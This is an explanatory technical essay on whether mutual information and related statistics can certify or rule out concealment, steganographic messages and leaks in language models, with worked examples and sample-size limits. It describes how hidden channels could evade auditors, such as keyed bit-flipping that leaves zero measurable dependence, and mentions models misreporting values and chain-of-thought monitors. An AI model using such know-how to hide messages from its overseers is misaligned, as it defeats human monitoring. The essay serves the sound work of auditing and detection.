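# Can information-theoretic measures reliably detect what a language model conceals?

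## What the measures measure, and what "concealed" means

Information theory measures uncertainty and statistical dependence. Shannon founded it in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) to study how accurately messages can be sent over a noisy channel such as a telephone line. Two of its quantities, mutual information and total correlation, capture dependence of any form between variables, which makes them appealing to people who audit language models. An auditor may suspect that a model holds a fact it does not state, that its ordinary-looking text carries a hidden message, or that its answers reveal a secret it has seen. Each suspicion implies that certain variables depend on each other, so an estimate of mutual information seems like natural evidence, but it is hard to work out which claim it supports.

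### From entropy to total correlation

The *entropy* of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, with natural logarithms it is the nat, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits. A fair coin has 1 bit of entropy, a coin that always lands heads has none, and a codeword that someone picks evenly at random from a list of 1,024 has 10 bits. *Conditional entropy*, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. The drop from the first to the second is the *mutual information*:

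I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, illustrates mutual information with playing cards. The suit of a random card has 2 bits of entropy. Learning the card's colour leaves two possible suits, or 1 bit of entropy, so colour carries 1 bit about suit. The card's face value carries 0 bits about suit, because every suit contains the same values.

A model can stand in for the deck. Suppose an auditor gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and somewhere in its answer the model writes either "begin" or "start". "Begin" goes with 0 and "start" with 1 in 75% of runs:

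| | "begin" | "start" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret bit is 0 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Secret bit is 1 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Before reading the word, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the secret. Afterwards the odds are three to one, so the observer can guess correctly three times in four. The remaining uncertainty is −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or about 0.81 bits, and the mutual information is therefore about 0.19 bits. That is little information per word, but a thousand such word choices, each for a different bit of a coded message, could carry up to about 189 bits to a partner who knows the code, more than the 128 bits in a common encryption key.

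*KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution p lies from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log (p(x)/q(x))

The divergence is zero only when p and q are identical. Chodrow imagines a player who believes that a deck holds all four suits equally, but someone has removed the black cards. The divergence is 0.69 nats, or 1 bit, per card, and the chance that a deck with equal suits would produce 100 draws like the real ones is around 10⁻³⁰. Mutual information is the divergence of the actual joint distribution from the one that would hold if the two variables were independent. In the table, independence would put 0.25 in every cell, and the formula again gives 0.19 bits. Mutual information is therefore zero only for independent variables, whereas the ordinary correlation coefficient can also be zero for variables with a strong but curved relationship.

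*Total correlation* extends the idea to any number of variables. It is the sum of their separate entropies minus their joint entropy, the uncertainty about all of them at once:

TC(X₁; …; Xₙ) = H(X₁) + … + H(Xₙ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ)

For two variables, total correlation equals mutual information, and it is zero only if all the variables are mutually independent. Suppose that the model above also picks a second word, which matches the secret bit 75% of the time, with errors independent of the first word's. The total correlation of the bit and the two words is about 0.38 bits. Of this, 0.33 bits is the mutual information between the secret bit and the pair of words, and 0.05 bits is dependence between the words themselves. The total alone does not separate the two parts, which is a problem for real text because grammar and topic make words depend on one another even when there is no secret.

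Mutual information between discrete variables also cannot exceed the entropy of either one, as McAllester and Stratos (2020) note in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. An auditor can use this limit with a *planted secret*, a random value the auditor chooses and places in the model's input or training data. If the secret comes from a list of 1,024 codewords, no output can carry more than 10 bits about it.

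A model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers it computes internally as it processes text, are continuous. The entropy of a continuous variable can be negative and changes with the units of measurement, but mutual information has neither problem. McAllester and Stratos express mutual information as the highest value attainable across all possible ways of sorting the continuous values into discrete bins.

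Much of what follows relies on the *data-processing inequality*, a theorem stating that processing a variable can never increase the information it carries about something else. For example, suppose a paraphrasing program has access only to the model's text and randomly swaps "begin" and "start" in one run out of five. The word now matches the secret 65% of the time instead of 75%, and the mutual information falls from 0.19 to 0.07 bits. A better paraphraser might lose less, but none that works from that word alone could raise the figure above 0.19.

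### Hidden knowledge, hidden messages and leaks

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives a precise form to the claim that a model holds knowledge it does not state. It defines knowledge of a fact as the ability to rank correct answers above plausible wrong ones. The ranking can be based on external scores, which use only the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, or on internal scores, which may use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score ranks the answers clearly better than every external score does.

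Their measure is a ranking score, not a number of bits, but it still relates two variables. The first is whether a candidate answer is true, and the second is either the activations or the observable output. The claim holds only if the activations predict whether the answer is true better than the output does. Anyone who uses the model can read its text. Whoever runs the model, and sometimes its customers, can see token probabilities, but only someone with access to the model's internals can see activations.

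Comparing the mutual information that a model's activations and output each have with the truth cannot, by itself, reveal concealment. The model computes its output from its activations, so by the data-processing inequality the full activations carry at least as much information about the truth as the output does, whether or not the model is honest. The model also computes its activations from the prompt, and a prompt such as "Is 7,919 prime?" already determines the right answer, even if the model can't work it out. High mutual information between activations and truth may therefore mean only that the activations still encode the question.

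With a *hidden message*, the variables are the text and the content it is supposed to carry. Such a message inside innocent-looking text is a *steganographic channel*. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes a Sender who writes the text, a Receiver who knows the code, and an Auditor who watches the exchange without knowing the code. It adds a Sentinel, a trusted agent about as capable as the Receiver but ignorant of the code. All four can see the text, but only the Sender and Receiver can see the hidden content. These two may be the same model at different moments, first writing out its reasoning and then acting on it.

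The Auditor thus lacks one of the two variables. The classical solution is to compare suspect text with a reference distribution of innocent text, and KL divergence is a natural measure for this. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues point out that no such reference exists for a model's reasoning, because collecting innocent samples requires already knowing which samples are innocent. They instead compare what the text enables the Receiver to do with what it enables the Sentinel to do.

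A *leak* is the simplest case to set up. The variables are a secret that the system has seen and the outputs that an outsider can observe. An auditor who planted the secret has both. Security researchers have measured leaks this way for years in systems other than language models. Chatzikokolakis, Chothia and Guha (2010) showed how to estimate leakage from trial runs alone, with a confidence interval that depends on the numbers of inputs, possible observations and samples. Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic (2013) turned the approach into software in *A tool for estimating information leakage*. An analyst runs the system with a range of secret values and records what an attacker might see, and the tool estimates how much the outputs reveal about the secret. Users have applied it to electronic passports and to the anonymity network Tor.

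### Why dependence is not yet concealment

When a model openly writes out a password it has seen, the mutual information between the password and the output is as large as possible, but the model conceals nothing. For a leak this hardly matters, because the harm is that an outsider learns the password, by whatever route. The other two claims also require that the information be available to the model or a confederate and withheld from the overseer. Mutual information alone does not measure either condition.

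Mutual information does not measure whether a particular reader can use the information in a text. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues observe that encrypting a text may preserve its mutual information with a label while making the label very hard for any realistic reader to predict. Some researchers therefore measure *usable information*, the improvement in prediction that a specified class of predictors can gain. Mutual information can also be zero even when someone can recover the secret. If a model uses a random key, shared with a confederate, to decide whether to flip a secret bit before sending it, the transmitted bit has exactly zero mutual information with the secret, but the confederate can recover the secret with the key. An auditor who compares only the text with the secret would find nothing, because the dependence appears only when the text and the key are taken together (a case of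 *synergy*).

Dependence may also concern the wrong thing. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, study monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer, to predict some property of the answer, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. Write X for the prompt, Z for the reasoning, O for the answer and Y for the property. When Y depends only on the answer and the prompt, the information that the reasoning carries about the answer splits exactly into two parts:

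I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The bar means "given", so every term counts only what the reasoning adds to the prompt. The left side can be large while the first term on the right is zero. For instance, the reasoning might reveal which variable names the code will use but nothing about whether the code cheats. They therefore conclude that dependence between reasoning and answer is necessary but not sufficient for the reasoning to help a monitor.

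They also show that the best possible monitor gains at most √(2·I(Y;Z|X)) in accuracy from reading the reasoning, with information in nats. For the secret bit and the word above, the information is 0.19 bits, or 0.13 nats. A bound of this form would allow a gain of 51 percentage points, but the real gain is 25, from 50% to 75%. The bound is therefore loose even for an ideal reader, and an actual monitor may gain far less than the ideal one.

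Whether information is withheld depends on what the overseer can see. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives a striking instance.

The model in that paper has to judge whether items are valid, and it answers YES every time, so its accuracy is exactly 50%. A constant answer has zero entropy, so by the ceiling above it carries no information about the truth. But the gap between the model's output scores for YES and NO ranks valid items above invalid ones, at 0.887 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reading this gap requires no special training or access to deeper activations. The model's verdict is therefore hidden from an overseer who sees only the text, but not from one who also sees the output scores.

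No statistic of this kind can establish concealment in the stronger sense, which requires intent. In *Shedding Light on Keeping People in the Dark*, Fallis (2020) argues that keeping someone in the dark about a proposition means intentionally causing them not to have a true belief in it. He faults earlier accounts for defining it by its possible means, such as withholding information. On his view, the always-YES model would count only if it answered that way in order to mislead, and its output scores can't show whether it did. Measures of dependence can at best support a claim of concealment in the weaker, purely informational sense that one party has access to something and another does not.

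### Any, how much, none

An auditor can ask three different questions about whichever variables they pick. The following sections test the claims about knowledge, messages and leaks against each question.

Estimates from finite samples often come out above zero even when the variables are independent, so a positive estimate does not establish that the output depends on the secret. To test for dependence, the auditor needs a *null distribution*, the range of values that the estimate takes when there is no dependence. A common way to get one is to shuffle the data so that each output is paired with a randomly chosen secret. If the true pairing gives a value far outside the shuffled range, some dependence is very likely present, though its size and meaning remain unknown.

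How many bits a text carries about something is a much harder question. McAllester and Stratos prove that a lower bound on mutual information guaranteed to hold for every possible distribution cannot grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. An auditor who wants to certify that a text carries hundreds of bits will therefore need assumptions, a planted secret, or both.

Failing to detect a dependence does not show that there is none. Suppose the model's word matched the secret bit 50.1% of the time. The mutual information would be about three millionths of a bit, and an auditor would need roughly a million runs to place the match rate two standard errors above chance. Chodrow makes the same point about telling a value of 10⁻⁶ from zero. Engineers who test cryptographic chips for accidental signals treat detecting a leak and asserting that there is none as separate tasks. *Confident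 Leakage Assessment* replaces the usual pass-or-fail test with confidence intervals so that an evaluator can do both. In practice, the evaluator can assert only that any leak in the measured signals is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

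## What a finite sample can certify: the logarithmic limit on lower bounds

An auditor has run a model N times, each time with a fresh secret, and has recorded each secret next to the output. From these N pairs the auditor wants to state that the outputs carry at least a certain number of bits about the secrets. A *distribution-free lower bound* with 99% confidence is a rule for computing that number which overshoots the true mutual information at most 1% of the time, whatever process produced the pairs. McAllester and Stratos prove that for N of 50 or more, any such rule returns, with probability at least 0.96, a number no larger than

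2 ln N + 5 nats

The ceiling is about 27 bits for 1,000 pairs and about 47 bits for 1,000,000. Doubling the number of pairs raises it by only 2 bits. It does not depend on how much information the outputs carry. If every output contained a full 128-bit encryption key, the auditor would still need more than 10¹⁸ pairs before the ceiling allowed a 128-bit certificate.

### Why the ceiling exists

The argument is easiest to follow for KL divergence. Suppose the auditor knows a distribution p exactly, has N samples from an unknown distribution q, and wants a lower bound on D(p‖q) that fails with probability at most δ. McAllester and Stratos show that this bound cannot exceed ln N nats, or about 10 bits for 1,000 samples. Their proof compares q with a slightly contaminated copy of itself.

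1. Mix a little of p into q, giving p a weight of 1/N: q̃ = (1 − 1/N) q + (1/N) p.
2. For every x, q̃(x) is at least p(x)/N, so the ratio p(x)/q̃(x) never exceeds N. D(p‖q̃) is the average logarithm of that ratio, so it is at most ln N.
3. The auditor's rule has to work for every distribution, including q̃. On samples from q̃ it may therefore return more than ln N with probability at most δ.
4. One way to draw a sample from q̃ is to roll an N-sided die, draw from p if it shows a 1, and draw from q otherwise. The chance of seeing no 1 in N rolls is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is at least 1/4 for N of 2 or more. When that happens, all the samples come from q.
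5. Suppose that on samples from q the rule returned more than ln N with probability above 4δ. On samples from q̃ it would then do so with probability above 4δ × 1/4 = δ, which contradicts step 3.

So the rule returns at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ, or 96% when δ is 1%. A large divergence means p often produces outputs that q almost never does, and N samples from q can't show whether q produces them almost never or about once in N samples.

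Mutual information is a KL divergence, so the same limit applies to it. Real auditors do not know either distribution exactly. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) restates the result for an auditor who has only samples from both, and concludes that the sample size must grow exponentially with the mutual information.

McAllester and Stratos derive the 2 ln N + 5 limit differently, using entropy. Certifying that a text carries 50 bits about a secret also certifies that the secret has at least 50 bits of entropy, and samples alone are poor evidence of high entropy. An auditor who draws 1,000 values and sees no repeats can't tell whether they came from an endless supply or from a list of 68 million, because more than 99% of the time, 1,000 draws from that list contain no repeats. The list has only 26 bits of entropy. The proof generalises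 this by replacing any distribution with one on a number of values proportional to N². The pattern of repeats in N draws almost always looks the same for both.

### The Donsker–Varadhan bound and an error in MINE

Many neural estimators of mutual information rely on an inequality that Donsker and Varadhan published in 1983. For any bounded function f that gives each x a score,

D(p‖q) ≥ E_p[f(x)] − ln E_q[e^f(x)]

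where E_p and E_q are averages over p and q. The two sides are equal when f(x) is ln(p(x)/q(x)). To estimate mutual information, researchers take true pairs for p and shuffled pairs for q, and train a network to score the true pairs high and the shuffled ones low.

The exponential makes the bound sensitive to rare high scores, which a sample can miss. Suppose the network scores each of 1,000 true pairs at 20 and each of 1,000 shuffled pairs at 0. The formula then gives 20 nats, or 29 bits. But perhaps one shuffled pair in 1,000 would also score 20. The true average of e^f would then be about 485,000 instead of 1, and the right-hand side would fall to 6.9 nats, or 10 bits, which is again ln 1,000. A sample of 1,000 shuffled pairs has about a 37% chance of missing every such pair.

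A theorem in *MINE* (Mutual Information Neural Estimation, 2018) appears to contradict this limit because of one faulty step in its proof, which McAllester and Stratos identified. The theorem gives a required sample size that grows only polynomially with M, the largest absolute value of the network's scores. Its proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average, given the range of the values. The proof applies the scores' range, −M to M, to their exponentials, which can reach e^M. With M = 10, the exponentials can reach about 22,026, not 10. Once the step is corrected, the required sample size grows exponentially with M.

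*Data-Efficient Mutual Information Neural Estimator* (2019) applies Hoeffding's inequality to the exponentials using their correct range, and computes the final estimate on held-out data. The required sample size then no longer depends on the network's size, but it still depends on the range of the exponentials.

### What the theorem leaves open

A certificate of 0.1 bits lies far below the ceiling, so an auditor can still prove that some dependence exists. The shuffling test from the previous section keeps its stated false-alarm rate at any sample size. As Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth (2020) point out in *Optimal rates for independence testing via U-statistic permutation tests*, this requires only that the data be exchangeable when the variables are independent.

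The logarithmic ceiling does not apply to every measure of dependence. *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) extends the theorem to a family of alternatives, including *total variation*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For true and shuffled pairs, total variation runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well an ideal judge could tell the two kinds of pair apart. Its ceiling is so close to 1 that it barely restricts the auditor. However, total variation is a poor measure of how much information an output reveals. It is 0.25 for the secret bit and the word "begin" or "start", 0.999 for an output that fully reveals a random 10-bit secret, and hardly more for one that reveals a 128-bit secret.

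An auditor can also use an estimate that isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound. McAllester and Stratos propose a *difference-of-entropies* estimator, based on the identity I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). It fits one model that predicts X alone and another that predicts X from Y, then subtracts the second model's average loss from the first's. Each average loss estimates a *cross-entropy*, and this estimate converges at the usual rate of 1/√N, even when the entropy is large. But a cross-entropy is higher than the corresponding entropy unless the model is perfect, so the difference between the two can be above or below the true mutual information.

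In the hardest test, the two variables were 128-dimensional Gaussians that shared 106.3 nats, and every estimator received 128 samples per training step. The difference-of-entropies estimator gave 104.2 nats, while an estimator that cannot exceed ln 128 gave 4.85. All the methods look better here than they would in an audit, because their settings were tuned against the known answer, which an auditor wouldn't have. On real text, the difference-of-entropies estimator gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for sentences and their translations. For shuffled pairs, which should share no information, it gave about −2.5 bits, an impossible value that shows the size of the error there.

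Overestimates are a greater danger to an auditor. If the model that predicts X alone is weak, its loss is too high, and the estimator reports information that does not exist. Ruling this out requires showing that no better predictor is possible. That would be a lower bound on entropy, which McAllester and Stratos compare to a proof that superintelligence doesn't exist. *F-BLEAU* (2019) is a tool for measuring leaks from systems whose workings the analyst can't see. No estimator can guarantee its accuracy on a finite sample from an arbitrary distribution, so the tool runs two kinds of estimator and picks whichever converges faster.

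The remaining option is to assume something about the distribution. Stefani, Huber and colleagues (2013), in *Confidence Intervals for the Mutual Information*, assume only that each variable has a known, finite number of possible values. They simulated a channel that flips a random bit 10% of the time, for which the true mutual information is 0.531 bits. With 100,000 samples, their simpler method gave a 95% interval of 0.38 to 0.69 bits, and their refined method gave one of 0.52 to 0.55 bits.

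This requires many more samples as the lists of values grow. For a secret and an output with 1,024 possible values each, the simpler formula requires about 145 million samples for an interval of plus or minus 2.9 bits.

For continuous variables, the usual assumption is smoothness. *Mutual Information Estimation via Triangular Transport Maps* (2026) bounds the error of one estimator when the densities are smooth and stay between fixed positive limits. One term of the bound shrinks as N^(−a), with a = 2α/(2α + d), where α describes the smoothness and d is the total number of dimensions of the two variables. If α = 2 and each variable is a single number, so that d = 2, halving this term takes 2.8 times as many samples. With the same α and d = 1,000, which is modest for a language model's activations, halving it takes 2²⁵¹ times as many.

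### Certifying 84 bits with a planted secret

Auditors do best with an assumption they can make true themselves. Suppose an auditor generates a random 128-bit secret for each of 500 trials, places it in the model's input, and gives the model's output to a *decoder*, a procedure that tries to recover the secret. The decoder recovers all 128 bits in 350 of the trials.

*Fano's inequality* turns the failure rate into bits. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, state it for a secret that is equally likely to take any of M values and a decoder that fails with probability ε:

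I ≥ log M − h(ε) − ε log(M − 1)

Here h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. Before seeing the decoder's guess, an observer has log M of uncertainty about the secret. Afterwards, the observer still doesn't know whether the guess is right, which leaves at most h(ε) of uncertainty. The guess is wrong a fraction ε of the time, and the secret could then be any of the other M − 1 values, which adds at most ε log(M − 1). Subtracting both terms from log M gives a lower bound on the information in the guess. Since the decoder works only from the output, the output carries at least as much information about the secret as the guess does, by the data-processing inequality.

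The observed failure rate is 30%, but the true rate may be higher, so the auditor should use an upper confidence limit. At 95% confidence, that limit is about 34%, and the inequality gives a lower bound of 128 − 0.9 − 43.5, or about 84 bits. At 99% confidence, the level in the theorem, the limit is about 35% and the lower bound is about 82 bits. The distribution-free ceiling for 500 samples is only 25 bits.

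The two results do not conflict, because the ceiling applies to distribution-free bounds and the auditor's certificate relies on knowing how the secret was generated. The ceiling comes from look-alike distributions in which the secret has only millions of possible values. An auditor who tossed 128 coins for each secret knows that no such distribution produced the data. In the identity I = H(secret) − H(secret|output), samples can't certify the first term, but the auditor knows it is exactly 128 bits by design. A lower bound on I then requires only an upper bound on the second term, which samples can provide. The difference-of-entropies estimator therefore also yields a true lower bound if the auditor replaces its first term with the known 128 bits, tests the decoder on fresh data and allows for sampling error.

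The certificate is therefore valid only if the secrets really came from fair coin tosses. If they came from a faulty generator with a 30-bit seed, they would look just as random in 500 trials, but the output could carry no more than 30 bits about them, so the certificate of 84 bits would be false.

The auditor also needs a working decoder, and so must know, guess or learn how the output encodes the secret. If a model encrypts the secret under a key that the auditor lacks, the decoder will fail every time and the certificate will be zero. The auditor also has to finalize the decoder before the scored trials begin. *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error* (Zheng and Benjamini, 2016) explains that testing a classifier on its own training data seriously biases the error rate.

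Karim and colleagues also warn that the bound from Fano's inequality may be far too low, and that it is exact only if all wrong guesses are equally likely and the error rate is the same for every guess. Suppose a decoder always recovers the first 120 bits of a 128-bit secret and guesses the last 8 at random. Its guesses carry 120 bits, but it gets the whole secret right only once in 256 trials, so the inequality certifies less than half a bit. The auditor could certify much more here by dividing the secret into 16 blocks of 8 bits, certifying each block separately at a stricter confidence level, and adding the results.

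Karim and colleagues apply the inequality to small language models that misreport a value stated earlier in the prompt. In one setting, on trials where Qwen2.5-3B gave a wrong value, a probe of its final layer recovered the right one 74% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. With around 50 possible values, that converts to about 3.4 bits out of 5.6, if the values were still equally likely on those trials. The decoder here is the probe, so the bits are in the model's activations, not its written output.

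### Why no sample can certify zero

An auditor who wants to clear a model instead needs an upper bound on the dependence. Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, shows that for many properties of an unknown distribution, a sample can support a bound in only one direction. For instance, a sample can support the claim that a density has at least three peaks, but never that it has at most three, because further peaks may be too small to show up. Mutual information behaves much the same way.

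No finite sample can certify that mutual information is exactly zero, even when the variables have short, known lists of values, so the auditor has to choose a tolerance, ε. In *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, Seyfried, Sen and Tomamichel (2025) work out how many samples it takes to distinguish zero mutual information from at least ε. For two variables with 1,024 values each and a tolerance of 0.01, it takes on the order of 100,000 samples, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A tolerance ten times smaller takes about ten times as many.

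If the variables can take infinitely many values, a given test can miss even a strong dependence. Consider two random numbers between 0 and 1 that are independent except that their thousandth binary digits always match. They share exactly 1 bit of information. An auditor who compares the thousandth digits will notice the match within a dozen or so samples, but one who doesn't know which digits to compare has infinitely many digits, and combinations of digits, to try.

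Berrett and colleagues prove a general version. For any test with a false-alarm rate of, say, 5%, some distribution with a given strength of dependence sets off the test barely more than 5% of the time. Yet for each such distribution, another test would detect the dependence from a modest number of samples. A test can have power against a whole class of dependencies only if the auditor assumes something about their form, such as smoothness, and a secret code in text need not be smooth in any sense.

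Auditors often have to ask a harder question, whether the output depends on the secret *given* the context, because the context may influence both. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that if the context is a continuous variable, a test whose false-alarm rate never exceeds 5% has at most a 5% chance of detecting any dependence, which is no better than raising an alarm at random 5% of the time.

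Intuitively, when the context is continuous, no two runs share a context, so there are no matching runs to shuffle. The far digits of the context might also contain a copy of the secret, and the context would then explain every match between secret and output. The theorem does not strictly cover prompts, because they are made of discrete tokens, but long prompts that never repeat raise much the same difficulty.

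Shah and Peters note two conditions under which an auditor can test conditional independence. If the context takes only a few values, the auditor can run an ordinary independence test within each. The auditor can also test it if they know how the secret is distributed given the context. A planted secret meets this second condition when the auditor draws it independently of the prompt. The auditor can then draw fresh secrets for the same prompts and outputs, and check whether the real secrets match the outputs better than the substitutes do. This controls false alarms, but a null result covers only the kinds of match the auditor scored.

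## Small alphabets: bias, false alarms and the samples needed

An audit is easiest when the secret and the output feature each take only a few values, like the planted bit and the choice between "begin" and "start". The auditor can count how often each combination occurs and put the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information. The result, called the *plug-in estimate*, approaches the true value as the sample grows. But when the secret and the feature are independent, the estimate is too high on average, and with many possible combinations the excess can be far larger than any real leak.

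### Why independent variables seem to share information

If a model ignores the secret bit and picks between the two words at random, each of the four combinations of bit and word should occur about 250 times in 1,000 runs, but the counts will almost never fit independence exactly. The plug-in estimate is the KL divergence of the observed table from the table expected under independence with the same row and column totals. KL divergence is never negative, so chance deviations in any direction push the estimate above zero and cannot cancel out.

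The size of the excess follows from a bias in entropy. Paninski (2003), in *Estimation of Entropy and Mutual Information*, shows that the plug-in estimate of an entropy is too low on average, because a sample usually looks more uneven than the distribution it came from (ten tosses of a fair coin seldom give five heads). For a variable with m possible values and a large sample, the shortfall is about (m − 1)/2N nats. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, applies this to each term of I = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y). If the variables have r and c values, the pair has rc, and the bias in nats is

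−(r − 1)/2N − (c − 1)/2N + (rc − 1)/2N = (r − 1)(c − 1)/2N

Dividing by ln 2 gives (r − 1)(c − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. The table compares this formula with the actual average estimate for independent variables whose values are all equally likely.

| Table | Formula, N = 1,000 | Actual average, N = 1,000 | Samples for a bias under 0.01 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 0.0007 bits | 0.0007 bits | 73 |
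| 16 × 16 | 0.16 bits | 0.17 bits | 16,000 |
| 256 × 256 | 47 bits | 5.7 bits | 4.7 million |

The formula assumes that every cell receives many samples. It gives a slightly low value for the 16 × 16 table, which has about four samples per cell, and an impossible one for the 256 × 256 table, where the mutual information cannot exceed 8 bits. With 1,000 samples spread over that table's 65,536 cells, almost every combination that occurs does so only once, so the secret seems to largely determine the output. Rare values can make the formula inaccurate even when cells have many samples on average. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (Wu and Yang, 2014) reproduces the next term in the expansion of the entropy bias. This term contains the sum of 1/p over all values, so a single value with a tiny probability p can make it enormous.

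A small bias can still matter if the true dependence is even smaller. In an example from Bâ, three age classes of drivers and four classes of insurance claim have a mutual information of 0.014 bits. With a sample of 100 drivers, the bias is about 0.043 bits, three times the true value.

Paninski also shows that the plug-in estimate of mutual information can be biased downward, contrary to the common belief that its bias is always upward. If the output repeats a secret with 16 values, only 16 of the 256 cells in the joint table can fill. The estimate then equals the plug-in entropy of the secret, which is about 0.01 bits too low at N = 1,000.

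### Corrections and what they leave behind

The *Miller–Madow correction* adds the missing (m − 1)/2N nats to each entropy. In the usual version, m is the number of distinct values in the sample. Bâ instead uses the number of possible values, which is equivalent to subtracting the bias given by the formula above from the plug-in estimate.

The two versions agree when every cell in the table is filled, but otherwise they can differ widely. For the output that repeats a 16-valued secret, the usual version brings the estimate back to about 4 bits, which is correct, while the full-table version lowers it to 3.83. For the independent variables with 256 values each, the usual version only reduces the estimate from 5.7 to 5.3 bits, and the full-table version gives about −41 bits.

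Another correction, the *jackknife*, recomputes the estimate with each observation left out in turn, then uses the changes to estimate the bias and subtract it. Panzeri and Treves (1996), in *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures*, calculate the average error for recordings of neurons, where data are scarce, and subtract it. *Dirichlet smoothing* adds imaginary observations to every cell. Paninski finds that when the sample is far smaller than the number of possible values, Miller–Madow removes only half a nat of the bias in entropy and the jackknife only one nat.

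No correction can remove the bias for every distribution. Wu and Yang explain that N samples allow an unbiased estimate only of polynomials of degree N or less in the probabilities, and entropy is not a polynomial.

Audits often measure the mutual information between a secret with few possible values and an output with many. If a secret bit is independent of a feature with 1,000 equally likely values, their true mutual information is zero, but the plug-in estimate from 1,000 samples averages about 0.63 bits out of a possible 1 bit. *Estimating the Mutual Information between two Discrete, Asymmetric Variables with Limited Samples* (2019) proposes an estimator for this situation.

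### Measuring a dead channel

A similar artefact appears when an auditor measures a hidden channel by how well a decoder reads it. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) tests a filter meant to destroy messages hidden in what an AI agent sends. A program hides random bits in a text, the filter rewrites the text, and a decoder tries to recover the bits.

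A common shortcut converts the decoder's accuracy a into a capacity of 1 − h(a) bits per hidden bit, where h is the coin entropy from Fano's inequality. If the filter has destroyed the message, the true accuracy is 50% and the capacity is zero. But the observed accuracy is rarely exactly 50%, and the formula gives a positive capacity for any other value. Metere puts the average error at about 0.1% of the full capacity. The decoders scored roughly 48% on text channels that the filter had closed, and an accuracy of 48% converts to 0.0012 bits.

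Metere instead estimates the mutual information between hidden and recovered bits, subtracts the Miller–Madow correction, and replaces negative results with zero. If the decoder returns the same bit every time, the estimate is correctly zero. If a useless decoder's output varies, the uncorrected mutual information has the same average error as the shortcut, 1/(2N ln 2) bits. Subtracting the correction removes this error, but replacing negative results with zero brings about half of it back. The average over many channels that carry no information comes out at zero only if the auditor keeps the negative values.

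### Telling a real dependence from chance

Even a corrected estimate could be the result of chance alone. The auditor can check this with the shuffling test described earlier, known as the *permutation test*, by comparing the plug-in estimate for the real pairs with the estimates from, say, 999 shuffles. If the secret and output are independent, the real estimate is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 results, apart from ties. A real estimate in the top 50 is therefore significant at the 5% level, meaning that an estimate from independent variables would rank that high at most 5% of the time.

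Shuffling preserves the number of samples and the row and column totals, so under independence the shuffled estimates have the same bias as the real one, and the auditor does not need to correct for it. With 999 shuffles the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so a stricter threshold requires more shuffles.

When every cell contains many samples, the auditor can skip the shuffling. By Wilks's theorem, if the variables are independent, 2N times the plug-in estimate in nats approximately follows a *chi-squared distribution* with (r − 1)(c − 1) degrees of freedom. A chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom is the distribution of the sum of k independent squared standard normal variables. Its mean is k, here (r − 1)(c − 1), which matches the bias formula. The resulting test is called the *G-test* and is closely related to Pearson's chi-squared test.

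For a 2 × 2 table, the 5% threshold is 3.84. With 1,000 samples, this corresponds to 0.0028 bits, about four times the average bias. Bâ simulated 2,000 datasets of independent pairs at each of several sizes. The statistic averaged 1.05 with 50 pairs and 1.00 with 500, against a theoretical value of 1. Subtracting the bias given by the formula from the estimate doesn't change the test's result, because the threshold falls by the same amount. The bias causes false alarms only if the auditor compares the raw estimate with zero, in which case almost every audit would raise one.

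The chi-squared approximation is unreliable for sparse tables. According to *A Normal Test for Independence via Generalized Mutual Information* (2022), many empty or nearly empty cells can greatly increase the false-alarm rate of Pearson's test. *A Monte Carlo comparison of categorical tests of independence* (2020) gives a rule of thumb that no more than 20–25% of cells should have an expected count below 5. With 1,000 samples and equally likely values, every cell of a 16 × 16 table has an expected count below 5. The chi-squared threshold for the mutual information estimate is then 0.19 bits. This threshold produces too many false alarms because the approximation puts the average estimate for independent variables at 0.16 bits, when it is actually 0.17.

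The permutation test avoids this problem, and *USP* (2021) describes it as a well-known but "surprisingly rarely applied" remedy. But it controls only false alarms. In a very sparse table, the shuffled estimates are nearly as high as the real one can get, so the test may miss a real dependence.

### How many samples detection takes

Suppose the secret bit and the word each take their two values equally often, and match in 55.9% of runs. Their mutual information is then 0.01 bits. The match rate is enough to work out how many runs an auditor needs to notice this. Its standard error over N runs is about 0.5/√N.

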